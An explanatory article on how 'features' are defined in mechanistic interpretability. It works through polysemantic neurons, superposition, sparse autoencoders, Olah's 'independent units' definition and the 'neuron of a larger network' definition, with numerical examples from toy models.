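# Features as the independent, repeatable units of neural network representations

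## How a network's activity is represented and why it is hard to read

A feature is one of the parts into which researchers can divide a neural network's internal activity to study it piece by piece. A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output using a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Engineers choose the training procedure, and the procedure sets the weights. Nobody writes down what the finished network computes, and interpretability is the attempt to find out afterwards. Much of mechanistic interpretability, the branch that studies the internal computation itself, assumes that features of some kind exist, but its practitioners disagree about what they are. Some definitions require that people can understand a feature, while others require only that it does not decompose into simpler independent parts.

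### Layers, neurons and directions

Each layer of a network turns one list of numbers into another. To compute each number in the new list, the layer multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the total through an activation function. A common activation function is ReLU, which keeps positive totals and replaces negative ones with zero.

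Suppose the incoming list is (2, 0, 1). With weights (1, −3, 0.5) and a bias of −1, the total is 2 + 0 + 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, which ReLU leaves unchanged. With weights (−1, 2, 0.5) and no bias, the total is −1.5, which ReLU changes to 0. If two more sets of weights give 1 and 0.7, the layer's output is (1.5, 0, 1, 0.7). In symbols, the layer computes $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + b)$, where each row of $W$ holds the weights for one output number.

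This list is the activation vector, or the layer's representation of the input. A different image or sentence produces a different list. Real activation vectors are much longer than four numbers. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studies a small language model whose only layer of this kind has an activation vector of 512 numbers.

We can read such a vector by looking at a single coordinate, such as the third, which here is 1, or by looking along a direction, which is a fixed combination of coordinates. For the direction (0.8, 0, 0.6, 0), we multiply it with the representation entry by entry and add the results, which gives 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.8. This number measures how far the representation points in that direction. A single coordinate is the special case of a direction with one 1 and zeros everywhere else.

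Whether individual coordinates deserve special attention depends on the architecture. They don't in a word embedding, the table that assigns each word its initial vector. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) explain why in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Multiplying every word's vector by an invertible matrix $M$, and the weights that come next by the inverse, $M^{-1}$, can change every coordinate of every vector but leaves the network's outputs the same. So "the third number in the embedding of *cat*" can't mean much by itself.

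An activation function such as ReLU removes this freedom because it acts on each coordinate separately. ReLU maps (1, −1) to (1, 0). But if we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, to roughly (1.41, 0), ReLU changes nothing, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The rotation has changed what the layer computes, so the original coordinates are special. Elhage and colleagues call this a privileged basis and keep the word "neuron" for the coordinates of a layer that has one. In a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, the inner layers that apply an activation function have neurons in this sense. The residual stream, the running vector that the transformer's components read from and add to, does not, because nothing in the design singles out its axes.

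A privileged basis makes training more likely to align meaningful quantities with neurons, but quite often they don't align.

### Neurons that respond to several things

If each neuron responded to one recognisable property of the input, a representation would be easy to divide into parts, because each neuron would be one part. Some neurons come close to this. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, and found neurons that fire for curves at a particular angle. They checked this by testing them on natural images and synthetic curves and by reading the weights that feed into the neurons. They also set the weights of a replacement by hand and got similar behaviour.

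Neuron 4e:55 in the same network responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. Researchers can check whether these share a subtle visual property by generating images that activate the neuron as strongly as possible. For 4e:55, these images contain whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, with no common ingredient. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic, and one that responds to only one thing is called monosemantic. Language models also have polysemantic neurons. One neuron in the model of Bricken and colleagues responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests, and Korean text.

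Polysemantic neurons make it hard to explain a network by following the weights from one neuron to the next, as Olah and colleagues want to do. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, and nobody can examine them one at a time.

Polysemantic neurons also seem to be common, at least in language models. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, cites an attempt to have GPT-4 write a short explanation for each of the roughly 307,000 neurons in the older model GPT-2. Only 5,203 of the explanations, under 2 percent, accounted for more than half of the variation in their neuron's activity. This shows that interpreting neurons one by one won't explain much of what the network represents. The remaining 98 percent aren't necessarily polysemantic, since a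 neuron may respond to one thing that is hard to describe briefly or that GPT-4 failed to spot.

### Linear representation and superposition

The usual response is to treat directions, rather than individual neurons, as the parts. This relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that each feature $i$ has a direction $W_i$, and that when several features are present with strengths $x_1, x_2, \ldots$, the representation is the sum $x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + \ldots$. The best-known illustration comes from word embeddings, where subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector near "queen". Chris Olah later restated the idea more carefully in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). On his account, a representation is linear if features combine by addition and a feature grows more intense by scaling. Whether each feature must also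 be a single direction is a separate question, which the earlier wording had mixed in. The feature can be an extremely complicated function of the input. Detecting a dog in a photograph, for example, is nonlinear, and only the step from "dog, with strength 2" to the activation vector is linear. Elhage and colleagues think there is good reason for networks to represent features this way, because a neuron in the next layer takes a weighted sum of its inputs and can therefore pick out a linearly stored feature in one step. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, on which all concepts have linear features, from a weak one, on which only some do, and they regard the hypothesis as a useful approximation in some settings.

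Superposition is the further idea that a network stores more features than its representation has dimensions. A space with $n$ dimensions has only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $n$. A network can therefore represent far more than $n$ features if it can function with a little interference, meaning that activating one feature also produces a small reading on others. In an exaggerated example, three features have directions 120 degrees apart in a plane. Activating one with strength 1 gives readings of 1, −0.5 and −0.5 along the three directions, and ReLU then sets the two false readings to zero. But when two are activated at once, each reads 0.5 instead of 1. The scheme therefore works best when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, so that few are active together. In a space with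 hundreds of dimensions, the angles can be much closer to 90 degrees and the interference much smaller. Elhage and colleagues trained toy networks on artificial data and saw superposition appear as they made the features sparser.

If a layer has more features than neurons, some neurons must take part in representing several features, so superposition would explain polysemantic neurons. In a suggestive example from InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues found a neuron that detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer has no such neuron and spreads the car signal over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Later layers can still tell cars and dogs apart as long as the two rarely appear in the same picture.

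A network can also have polysemantic neurons without superposition. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) lists other possible causes. The features might be few enough to sit at right angles to each other but not line up with individual neurons, or random noise during training might push the network to spread one feature redundantly over several neurons. Bricken and colleagues found a cause that is harder to eliminate by design. They trained networks in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and the neurons were still polysemantic.

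They explain this with a small calculation. Four equally common situations, A to D, each call for a different next word, and a single neuron is either on or off. If the neuron fires only in A, the network predicts A perfectly and guesses among three words the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires in both A and B, the network always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training reduces loss, so it favours the neuron with two meanings. Barez and colleagues therefore still list superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

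### How a sparse autoencoder works

If superposition is roughly right, a researcher has the activation vectors but doesn't know the feature directions or their strengths on any given input. Recovering both is called dictionary learning. The task is to find a long list of directions such that every activation vector is close to a weighted sum of just a few of them. Without the limit to a few, the problem would have no definite solution, because there are more unknown strengths than coordinates.

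The tool that most researchers have used for this is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It is a small second network that learns to rebuild the activation vectors of the first, which itself stays unchanged. Bricken and colleagues trained theirs on 8 billion vectors from their 512-neuron layer. Each vector $x$ goes through two steps. An encoder turns it into a longer list of numbers,

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}),$$

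and the units of this longer list are the latents. Because of the ReLU their values are never negative, so a latent is either off or on to some degree. A decoder then tries to rebuild the original vector from them:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

Each column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the direction that belongs to one latent, and the decoder simply adds up these directions in proportion to how active the latents are. Training adjusts all the weights to make the following loss small on average:

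$$L(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x).$$

The left-hand term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The right-hand term penalizes all activity in the latents, with a strength set by $\lambda$.

The earlier vector (1.5, 0, 1, 0.7) shows the tradeoff between the two terms. Suppose one latent has the direction (0.8, 0, 0.6, 0) and the value 1.8, and another has the direction (0, 0, 0, 1) and the value 0.7. Ignoring the biases, the decoder returns (1.44, 0, 1.08, 0.7), with a squared error of 0.01. The latents sum to 2.5, so with $\lambda = 0.1$ the loss is 0.26. A dictionary that copied the four neurons would rebuild the vector perfectly, but its latents would sum to 3.2 and its loss would be 0.32. The description with two active latents therefore has the lower loss, despite its small reconstruction error. A larger $\lambda$ favors such descriptions more strongly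 but makes reconstruction worse.

Training could lower an SAE's penalty, and change nothing else, by making the latents tiny and the decoder's columns huge, so researchers usually fix each column's length at 1. Even then, the penalty makes latents weaker than they should be. Newer designs avoid this. The Top-k SAE, for example, drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ most active latents for each input. Researchers also have to choose the number of latents beforehand. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on the same kind of vector, and did most of their analysis on one with 4,096.

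One of those 4,096 latents responds to Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13 percent of the tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data, but 81 percent of the tokens that activate this latent. When Bricken and colleagues switched the latent off, the model got worse at predicting Arabic characters. The neuron whose activity most resembles it responds to a mixture of non-English languages, so nobody would have found the latent by going through the neurons. They say they picked such examples because they are easy to analyse.

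A latent is a unit in the dictionary that a particular SAE has learned, while a feature is the hypothesised unit of the representation itself, which would exist whether or not anyone had trained an SAE. Many papers use "feature" for both, saying for example that an SAE has found the model's "Arabic script feature". Bricken and colleagues call all their learned units features, and *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) applies the word to any of the numbers that represent an input. Calling a latent a feature assumes that it matches a unit of the network's representation, which needs evidence. The early paper *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) kept the two apart, with one symbol for the network's features and another for the learned ones that ought to approximate them. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse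 Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, say "latent" for the learned unit, and the textbook chapter on SAEs in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the decoder's columns "candidate feature directions". Training can guarantee little more than candidates, because the loss rewards short and accurate descriptions of activation vectors and has no term for what the network goes on to do with them.

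The same 512 numbers can be described in terms of 512 neurons, 4,096 latents, or 131,072 latents. How should we divide this activity into parts, and what would make one division more correct than the others?

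## Olah's definition: features as independent units

Chris Olah, first author of *Zoom In*, offered a definition of "feature" in an informal note of 27 June 2022, *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*. Most of the note compares neural networks with computer programs, but a list of questions and answers near the end includes four short paragraphs on what he means by the term. He starts by admitting that a satisfying definition is surprisingly hard to find.

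The easy answer, according to Olah, is that a feature is something like the curve or car detectors in InceptionV1. On this view, a feature is a meaningful property of the input that people can put into words and the network encodes as a direction. Olah objects that this is human-centric because it rules out in advance any feature that people don't understand.

Other researchers call any function of the input a feature. Elhage and colleagues cite work on adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to make a network err) for this usage. It includes features that nobody understands, but also nearly everything else. Whether a photograph has an even number of red pixels is a function of the input, so it would count as a feature even if the network did not represent it. Olah objects that if "car" and "cat" are functions of the input, so is any combination of the two. A car detector seems to him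 to track an important latent variable, meaning a hidden quantity that helps to explain the data (not a sparse autoencoder latent), while a "car and cat detector" seems to be an arbitrary mixture. He would like a definition that distinguishes the two.

Olah prefers to define features as the "independent units" that a network's representation decomposes into. Unlike the easy answer, this definition doesn't require that anyone be able to name the unit or that the unit be a direction. It also starts from the representation instead of the input, so a property that the network doesn't represent can't be one of its features. Olah mentions one other definition that doesn't depend on people, in which features are the things that would each ideally have their own neuron if the network had enough neurons.

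Almost everything now hangs on the word "independent", because a representation decomposes into mixtures too. Suppose a layer represents cars with the direction $c$ and cats with the direction $k$, at strengths $x$ and $y$. Then

$$x\,c + y\,k = (x+y)\,\frac{c+k}{2} + (x-y)\,\frac{c-k}{2}.$$

The left-hand side describes the representation in terms of "car" and "cat", and the right-hand side in terms of "car plus cat" and "car minus cat". Both descriptions are exact and have two parts, and the two strengths in either description can be calculated from those in the other. So if "car" is a feature and "car plus cat" isn't, the first pair must be independent in some way that the second is not.

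### What "independent" can mean

Two quantities are *statistically independent* if learning the value of one doesn't change the probabilities for the other. They are *separately variable* if each can change while the other stays the same. They are *separately understandable* if a person can say what one of them means without checking the other.

Two features can be separately variable without being statistically independent. For example, a photograph can show a car whose wheels are hidden in snow, or a bicycle's wheels with no car, but photographs with cars are much more likely than others to show wheels. Statistical independence does imply separate variability. If cars and cats are statistically independent, and each is sometimes present and sometimes absent, then all four combinations must occur. Separate understandability differs from both because it depends partly on what people can grasp.

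Olah uses "independent" in more than one of these ways. In a passage on word embeddings, he writes that "independent aspects of words", such as singular–plural and male–female, have different directions. The words "king", "kings", "queen" and "queens" show that number and gender vary separately, but he makes no claim about how often the combinations occur. In the main text, he wants to break activations into "independently understandable pieces". In the definition, he uses the word without qualification. His remark that a car detector tracks a latent variable hints at a statistical meaning but does not establish one.

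*Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a companion paper from the same day, defines independence in terms of understanding: features are the "independently understandable components" of a representation. This fits poorly with the note's objection to human-centric definitions, since "understandable" seems to bring in human understanding again. But the paper also allows for "alien features", which are real features of the network that people find hard to understand. The two statements are consistent if "independently understandable" means that what there is to understand about a component doesn't depend on the other components, whether or not anyone has understood it.

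*Toy Models of Superposition*, which followed in September 2022, has a similar definition. Elhage and colleagues call a representation decomposable if it can be broken into features whose meaning doesn't depend on the values of other features. A coordinate that meant "cat" when its neighbour was positive and "car" when its neighbour was negative would fail this test, because nobody could interpret it without knowing its neighbour's value.

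They illustrate the idea with sixteen items, made from four shapes in four colours. One possible code has sixteen neurons, one for "red triangle", another for "red square", and so on. A decomposed code needs only eight, four for shape and four for colour, and the triangle neuron means the same thing whatever the colour. Shape as a whole and colour as a whole can be understood separately, and they can also vary separately, since any shape can go with any colour. But the triangle and square neurons can never be active together for a single item, so they are neither statistically independent nor free to vary separately.

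Elhage and colleagues don't require features to be statistically independent. Their open questions include how superposition changes if features are not independent, and whether a network can pack features more efficiently when they tend not to occur together. These questions would make no sense if features were statistically independent by definition.

### The car and the cat in numbers

The statistical meaning is still the easiest to apply to Olah's example, and it gives the answer he wants. Suppose a car and a cat each appear in 1 percent of pictures, independently of each other, and each has strength 1 when present.

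| The picture shows | Share of pictures | Car plus cat | Car minus cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 98.01% | 0 | 0 |
| a car only | 0.99% | 1 | 1 |
| a cat only | 0.99% | 1 | −1 |
| both | 0.01% | 2 | 0 |

The sum is non-zero in the last three rows, which make up 1.99 percent of all pictures. The difference is non-zero in pictures with a car or a cat but not both, and the sum is non-zero in 100 percent of those. If the sum and the difference were independent, the two percentages would be equal. The equivalent percentages are equal for the original pair, car and cat, because a car appears in 1 percent of all pictures and in 1 percent of pictures with a cat.

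Correlation does not detect this dependence. The sum is 1 whether the difference is 1 or −1, so the two cases cancel. The covariance of $x+y$ and $x-y$ is the variance of $x$ minus the variance of $y$, which is zero here. A method that uses only variances and correlations therefore cannot distinguish "car" and "cat" from their mixtures.

*$\sigma$-PCA* (2023), a paper on learning such decompositions, illustrates the problem with data points spread evenly over a square. The variance is the same in every direction, so it can't determine where the axes should go, but independence can. If the axes run parallel to the sides, knowing a point's horizontal position doesn't help predict its vertical position. If they run along the diagonals, a point at the far end of one axis must be at the middle of the other. Only axes parallel to the sides give independent coordinates, although we could still swap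 the two axes or flip their signs.

There is also a way to find "car" and "cat" without knowing about them in advance. Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, sets out the mathematics of recovering independent quantities when we can observe only mixtures of them. The classical idea is that a mixture of independent quantities tends to look more like a Gaussian, the familiar bell curve, than its ingredients do. One measure of the departure from a Gaussian is excess kurtosis, which for a quantity with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ is

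$$\mathrm{kurt}(x) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(x-m)^4]}{\sigma^4} - 3.$$

This measure is 0 for a Gaussian. For "car" it is about 95, because "car" is almost always 0 and very occasionally 1. For both the sum and the difference it is exactly half that, about 47.5. Forré proves that, in general, when independent ingredients are scaled to equal variance, no mixture of them is further from 0 on this measure than the most extreme ingredient. A search for the most extreme directions would therefore find "car" and "cat" without anyone having to recognise them.

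We can't expect exact independence in real pictures. Suppose cars and cats each appear in 1 percent of pictures but never together. Then "car" and "cat" are dependent, since seeing a car rules out a cat. We can measure how dependent two quantities are by their mutual information, the average number of bits that one reveals about the other. It is about 0.00015 bits for "car" and "cat" and about 0.14 bits for their sum and difference, roughly a thousand times as much. So Olah's distinction still holds if "independent" means "as independent as possible".

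The relaxed criterion gives a questionable result when two things really do go together. Suppose 1 percent of pictures show a car with its wheels, and another 1 percent show wheels without a car. "Car" and "wheels" then share about 0.06 bits of information. If we replace "wheels" with "wheels minus car", or "wheels on something other than a car", the figure drops to 0.00015 bits. By the relaxed criterion, this mixture is a better unit than "wheels", one of its ingredients. "Wheels on something other than a car" may be a good unit, but anyone who accepts it will find it hard to call "cat minus car" obviously artificial, unless independence is the only thing that matters.

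### Where independence is not enough

For Gaussian quantities even exact independence fails to choose between the ingredients and the mixtures. Take two independent Gaussian quantities $x$ and $y$, both with mean 0 and variance 1. The probability density of a pair of values is proportional to

$$e^{-x^2/2}\,e^{-y^2/2} = e^{-(x^2+y^2)/2},$$

which depends only on how far the point $(x, y)$ is from the origin. A rotation of the axes doesn't change that distance. If $u$ and $v$ are the coordinates after any rotation, then $x^2+y^2 = u^2+v^2$, and the density splits into a factor for $u$ and a factor for $v$ just as it did before. So $u$ and $v$ are independent too. A rotation by 45 degrees gives $u = (x+y)/\sqrt{2}$ and $v = (x-y)/\sqrt{2}$ (up to the order and sign of the axes), which are the sum and the difference again. This time they are exactly as independent as the quantities they came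 from.

In the picture from *$\sigma$-PCA*, the square has become a circle, which has no sides to line the axes up with. Statisticians met the same difficulty decades ago in factor analysis, a method for explaining many measurements by a few hidden factors. According to *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023), they call it factor rotation. The rotated factors predict exactly the same data but assign quite different hidden values to each case.

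If the variances are unequal, the circle becomes an ellipse, and we could choose its long and short axes as the units. But this works only if the units have to be perpendicular, and features in superposition are not all perpendicular. Without that requirement, we can squash the ellipse into a circle, rotate it, and stretch it back, which gives another independent pair whose directions are not at right angles. Forré shows that Gaussian quantities are the only exception of this kind, and that under suitable assumptions the data determine non-Gaussian ingredients up to their order, sign, scale and offset.

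How much this matters for neural networks depends on the features. A feature that is absent from most inputs, such as a cat or a line of Arabic script, is far from Gaussian. The risk is greater for a feature that every input has to some degree and that varies around an average, as the brightness of a photograph might. A neuron can also look Gaussian when the features it combines do not. Elhage and colleagues point out in a footnote that, by the central limit theorem, a superposition of sparse variables looks more Gaussian as more variables are added. In that case the features could still be found, but they would be hard to detect from a single neuron.

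Statistical independence also allows some mixtures that are not sums. Suppose cars and cats each appear in half of all pictures, independently, and let a third quantity be 1 when exactly one of them is present and 0 otherwise. This quantity is statistically independent of "car", because it is 1 half the time whether or not there is a car. So "car" and "exactly one of car and cat" are independent, just as "car" and "cat" are. If the representation is linear, no change of directions can produce this pair from the original one. But Olah's definition does not refer to directions, so excluding such a pair requires some other reason.

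One way out is to ask for something other than independence. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, propose a formal definition that makes no reference to human concepts either. They require every representation to be a weighted sum of at most $K$ units from a fixed list, and they require the units to be distinguishable, so that one small combination can't pass for another. If $\mu$ is the largest overlap between any two units, their condition is

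$$\mu < \frac{1}{2K-1}.$$

Hu and colleagues measure overlap in a geometry that they derive from the data, but ordinary geometry is enough to illustrate the idea. The three directions from the earlier example of superposition, 120 degrees apart, have an overlap of 0.5. If two units may be active at once, the limit is 1/3. These directions exceed it, and their activations can in fact be confused. Activating the first two at strength 1 produces the same vector as activating the third at strength −1, so we can't tell from the vector which happened.

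Distinguishability doesn't rule out the car-and-cat mixtures. If the directions for "car" and "cat" are perpendicular and equally long, then so are the directions for their sum and difference, and each pair has an overlap of zero. The cap on the number of active units favours "car" and "cat". A picture with just a car needs one active unit if the units are "car" and "cat", but two if they are the sum and difference. Averaged over all the pictures in the first example, the number of active units is 0.02 for "car" and "cat" and 0.0397 for the sum and difference. Sparsity is therefore the criterion that selects the units here, much as it is in a sparse autoencoder, whereas Olah's wording used independence. Sparse features aren't necessarily independent, because rare things can still always appear together.

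### "Repeatable" is a later addition

The longer phrase "independent, repeatable units" comes from the first version of Bereska and Gavves's review, of April 2024, which credits it to Olah, although his note never uses the word "repeatable". The later version of the review drops the word and describes features as units that we cannot decompose into simpler independent factors.

The phrase could mean that the network reuses the same unit across many inputs, that rerunning a method finds the same unit again, or that the unit also appears in other networks. These claims are separate. For example, an SAE might learn the same latent in every run on one network even though no other network has anything similar.

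Reuse across inputs is the easiest requirement to justify in a definition. Without it, we could treat every activation vector as a separate unit and "decompose" each representation into one part. Olah doesn't state this requirement, but a linear representation implies it, because each feature keeps the same direction across inputs. The fixed list of units that Hu and colleagues use also implies it.

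Among the early texts, *Toy Models of Superposition* gives the best support for the idea that features recur in other networks. Elhage and colleagues mention "the same features forming reliably across models" as one sign that features are more than arbitrary functions, and they give curve detectors in vision models as an example. They offer this as an observation about features, and it is less clear that it belongs in a definition, since a network could in principle use a good unit that no other network has learned.

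None of these texts defines features by whether a method finds them again. Hu and colleagues measure what they call stability, which is how well the units in one trained dictionary stay distinguishable from each other. They report average scores above 0.98, on a scale from 0 to 1, for their own type of SAE in all eight combinations of model and dataset that they tested. This measure doesn't test whether a second training run would learn the same dictionary.

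Dropping "repeatable" was probably an improvement, because the word doesn't exclude mixtures. InceptionV1's cat-and-car neuron consistently responds to the same mixture, and a second network might conceivably have a neuron just like it. The later wording excludes this mixture if cats and cars count as simpler independent factors, but it doesn't explain what "simpler" means. InceptionV1 builds its car detector from detectors for windows and wheels, which seem simpler than cars. "Car" could still be a unit of the layer that contains the car detector, because the result of combining those detectors may be a single quantity that varies on its own.

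### Olah's doubts and the appeal to Lakatos

Olah calls his preferred definition "a bit fuzzier" than the easy answer and only suspects that it might capture something more fundamental. He also thinks the lack of a good definition isn't necessarily bad, because people sometimes have to struggle with many definitions of a thing to understand it.

Olah points to *Proofs and Refutations* by Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of mathematics. In the book, a class discusses a theorem that relates the corners, edges and faces of polyhedra. The students keep finding strange solids for which the theorem fails, and each time the class has to decide whether to change the theorem, the proof, or the definition of a polyhedron. They understand the subject better at the end, even though they began without knowing exactly what they were talking about. Olah's discussion of features proceeds in a similar way. He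 tests "any function of the input" against the car-and-cat mixture, and he gives up "articulable property" because of features that nobody can articulate. If "independent" means statistically independent, the Gaussian case is a counterexample to his own proposal.

Researchers have not settled on a definition since, as *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) reports. It offers a different intuition, that a feature is a unit of data useful for future computations. On this view, a unit can be a feature without being independent of the others, as long as the network can use it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four kinds of object that are called features: neurons, directions, the dictionary elements of an SAE, and the nodes of a circuit. All four are internal parts of a network that a researcher can intervene on. The paper attributes the ambiguity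 to real disagreement about the right level at which to analyse a network.

Within three months, Olah had moved on from this definition. *Toy Models of Superposition*, which he wrote with Elhage and colleagues, considers three working definitions of a feature, and "independent units" is not among them. The paper treats independence as part of decomposability, a property that a representation may or may not have. It defines "feature" using the other candidate from Olah's note, the neuron in a larger network. It also cites Lakatos, and warns against becoming attached to any definition too early.

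## Features as the neurons of a larger network

In September 2022, Elhage and colleagues defined a feature as a property of the input that "a sufficiently large neural network will reliably dedicate a neuron to representing." Their example is the curve detector, which appears in sufficiently sophisticated vision networks. The network in the definition can be larger than the one under study. Cats and cars can therefore count as separate features even though one neuron in InceptionV1 responds to both cat faces and car fronts, because Elhage and colleagues hope that a network with more neurons would give each its own.

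They preferred this definition because it avoids the faults that Olah had found in "any function of the input" and "any property that people understand". AlphaFold, a network that predicts how proteins fold, might learn an important chemical structure that chemists do not at first understand. They want to call that structure a feature, and the new definition allows it. The definition also excludes whether a photograph has an odd or even number of red pixels, unless large networks turn out to use that property. It fits their account of superposition as well, in which a network behaves like a noisy simulation of a larger, sparser one. The features are then the neurons of the larger network, which the smaller network compresses into fewer dimensions.

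### Why the definition is circular

Elhage and colleagues call the definition "slightly circular" but don't explain why. To check whether a neuron is dedicated to one property, we must already know what counts as one property. The InceptionV1 neuron would be perfectly dedicated if "cat face, car front or cat leg" counted as a single property. "Sufficiently large" has a similar problem, because its natural reading, "large enough for every feature to have its own neuron", uses the word being defined.

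A footnote in the paper suggests a better reading, on which each feature has its own threshold. We can write it as

$$f \text{ is a feature} \iff \text{there is a size } N_f \text{ such that every network larger than } N_f \text{ has a neuron for } f.$$

The required network size can differ from feature to feature, so no single network has to be large enough for all features at once. This matters because Elhage and colleagues often imagine an infinite number of features of ever smaller importance, and they expect even very large networks to keep many of them in superposition. Any particular feature should still get its own neuron in a large enough network, provided that some features matter more than others. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* paraphrases features as what an "infinitely large" network might devote a neuron to, which omits that the required size depends on the feature.

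The word "reliably" also makes the definition easier to test than the wording in Olah's note, which referred to what would *ideally* have its own neuron. Bereska and Gavves keep "ideally". "Reliably" implies a prediction about training that someone could check by training larger networks, though the check works best for features that have already appeared as neurons, such as curves. According to the same footnote, the definition doesn't help with features that researchers only hypothesise or observe in superposition, which is the much more common case.

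### A small network with known features

Nobody has the imagined larger network, so Elhage and colleagues made up its activations. They generated lists $x$ of $n$ numbers and treated each number as the activity of one neuron in an idealised network without superposition. Each $x_i$ is therefore a feature by stipulation. It is 0 with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A small network has to compress the list into $m$ numbers, where $m$ is less than $n$, and then restore it:

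$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b).$$

Column $W_i$ of the matrix is the direction of feature $i$ in the small representation $h$. Multiplying by $W^T$ measures how far $h$ points along each of these directions, and the bias $b$ shifts the readings before the ReLU. Training minimises

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2,$$

where the importance $I_i$ sets the cost of errors on feature $i$.

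In one experiment, the network had two dimensions for five features of different importance. When every feature was always present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and did not represent the other three. At 80 percent sparsity it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90 percent it stored all five in a pentagon. Networks with 20 features in 5 dimensions, or 80 in 20, behaved similarly. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI independently replicated the basic results.

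The ReLU is essential. Without it, a network never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions, and the loss shows why. For this linear version it is roughly

$$\sum_i I_i\,(1-\lVert W_i\rVert^2)^2 \;+\; \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,(W_j\cdot W_i)^2.$$

The left-hand sum falls as the network represents more features at full length. The right-hand sum is the interference, which grows whenever two directions overlap, positively or negatively. A ReLU makes the negative overlaps harmless when only one feature is active, as with the three directions 120 degrees apart.

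In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work out the simplest case, in which a network represents two features in one dimension. The features are independent, and each is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. The network stores their difference, $h = x_1 - x_2$, and reads them as $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$. Both readings are correct unless both features are present, when $h$ is 0 and both features are read as absent. This happens with probability $p^2$ and causes an error on each feature, so the expected loss is $2p^2$. Storing one feature perfectly and always reading the other as 0 gives an expected loss of $p$, so sharing the dimension is better when $p$ is below one half. At $p = 0.1$, the loss is 0.02 with sharing and 0.1 without. A linear readout of the same $h$ explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features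 are.

### Five features in a plane

The pentagon works on the same principle, but some of its overlaps are positive, and the bias has to deal with them. The five directions are 72 degrees apart, so each feature has two neighbours at 72 degrees and two more distant features at 144 degrees. The cosines of these angles are 0.309 and −0.809. Suppose that all five directions have the same squared length $r^2$ and the same bias $b$, and that one feature is active at intensity 1. Before the ReLU, the readings are

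$$r^2 + b \ \text{(itself)}, \qquad 0.309\,r^2 + b \ \text{(neighbours)}, \qquad -0.809\,r^2 + b \ \text{(the other two)}.$$

To get 1 for the active feature and 0 for its neighbours, we need $r^2 + b = 1$ and $0.309\,r^2 + b = 0$, which gives $r^2 = 1.447$ and $b = -0.447$. The two distant features then get a reading of about −1.62, which the ReLU sets to zero, so two numbers are enough to produce all five outputs exactly.

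Other inputs are less fortunate:

| Active features | What the network returns |
|---|---|
| one at intensity 1 | that feature at 1 |
| one at intensity 0.5 | that feature at 0.28 |
| one at intensity 0.3 | nothing |
| two neighbours at intensity 1 | both features at 1.45 |
| two non-neighbours at intensity 1 | neither of them, but the feature between them at 0.45 |

The bias subtracts 0.447 from every reading, so weak features shrink or vanish. When two neighbouring features are present, each adds 0.447 to the other's reading, which cancels the bias. When two non-neighbouring features are present, each subtracts 1.171 from the other's reading, leaving 1.447 − 1.171 − 0.447, which is below zero. The absent feature between them receives 0.447 from each and still reads 0.447 after the bias, so the network detects it and misses the two features that are present.

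Such mistakes matter little if they are rare. In another experiment, Elhage and colleagues made all five features equally important, with each present 5 percent of the time, so 97.7 percent of inputs contain at most one feature. If each feature were present half the time, only 19 percent would. The bias of −0.447 suits features at intensity 1, but the training data also contain weaker intensities, so a trained network learns a compromise value.

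The arrangement depends on how often the features occur. When Elhage and colleagues made one of the five features about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best solution changed abruptly from a pentagon to two opposite pairs, with the rare feature left out. Training did not always find the best solution, so they fitted each network several times and kept the one with the lowest loss. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) gives a reason to expect this by identifying regular polygons with different numbers of corners as critical points of the toy model, where the slope of the loss is zero. These results are awkward for a definition that relies on what networks *reliably* do, because even with five known features, the result can depend on a small change in frequency or on the luck of a training run.

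### From the toy network to a trained one

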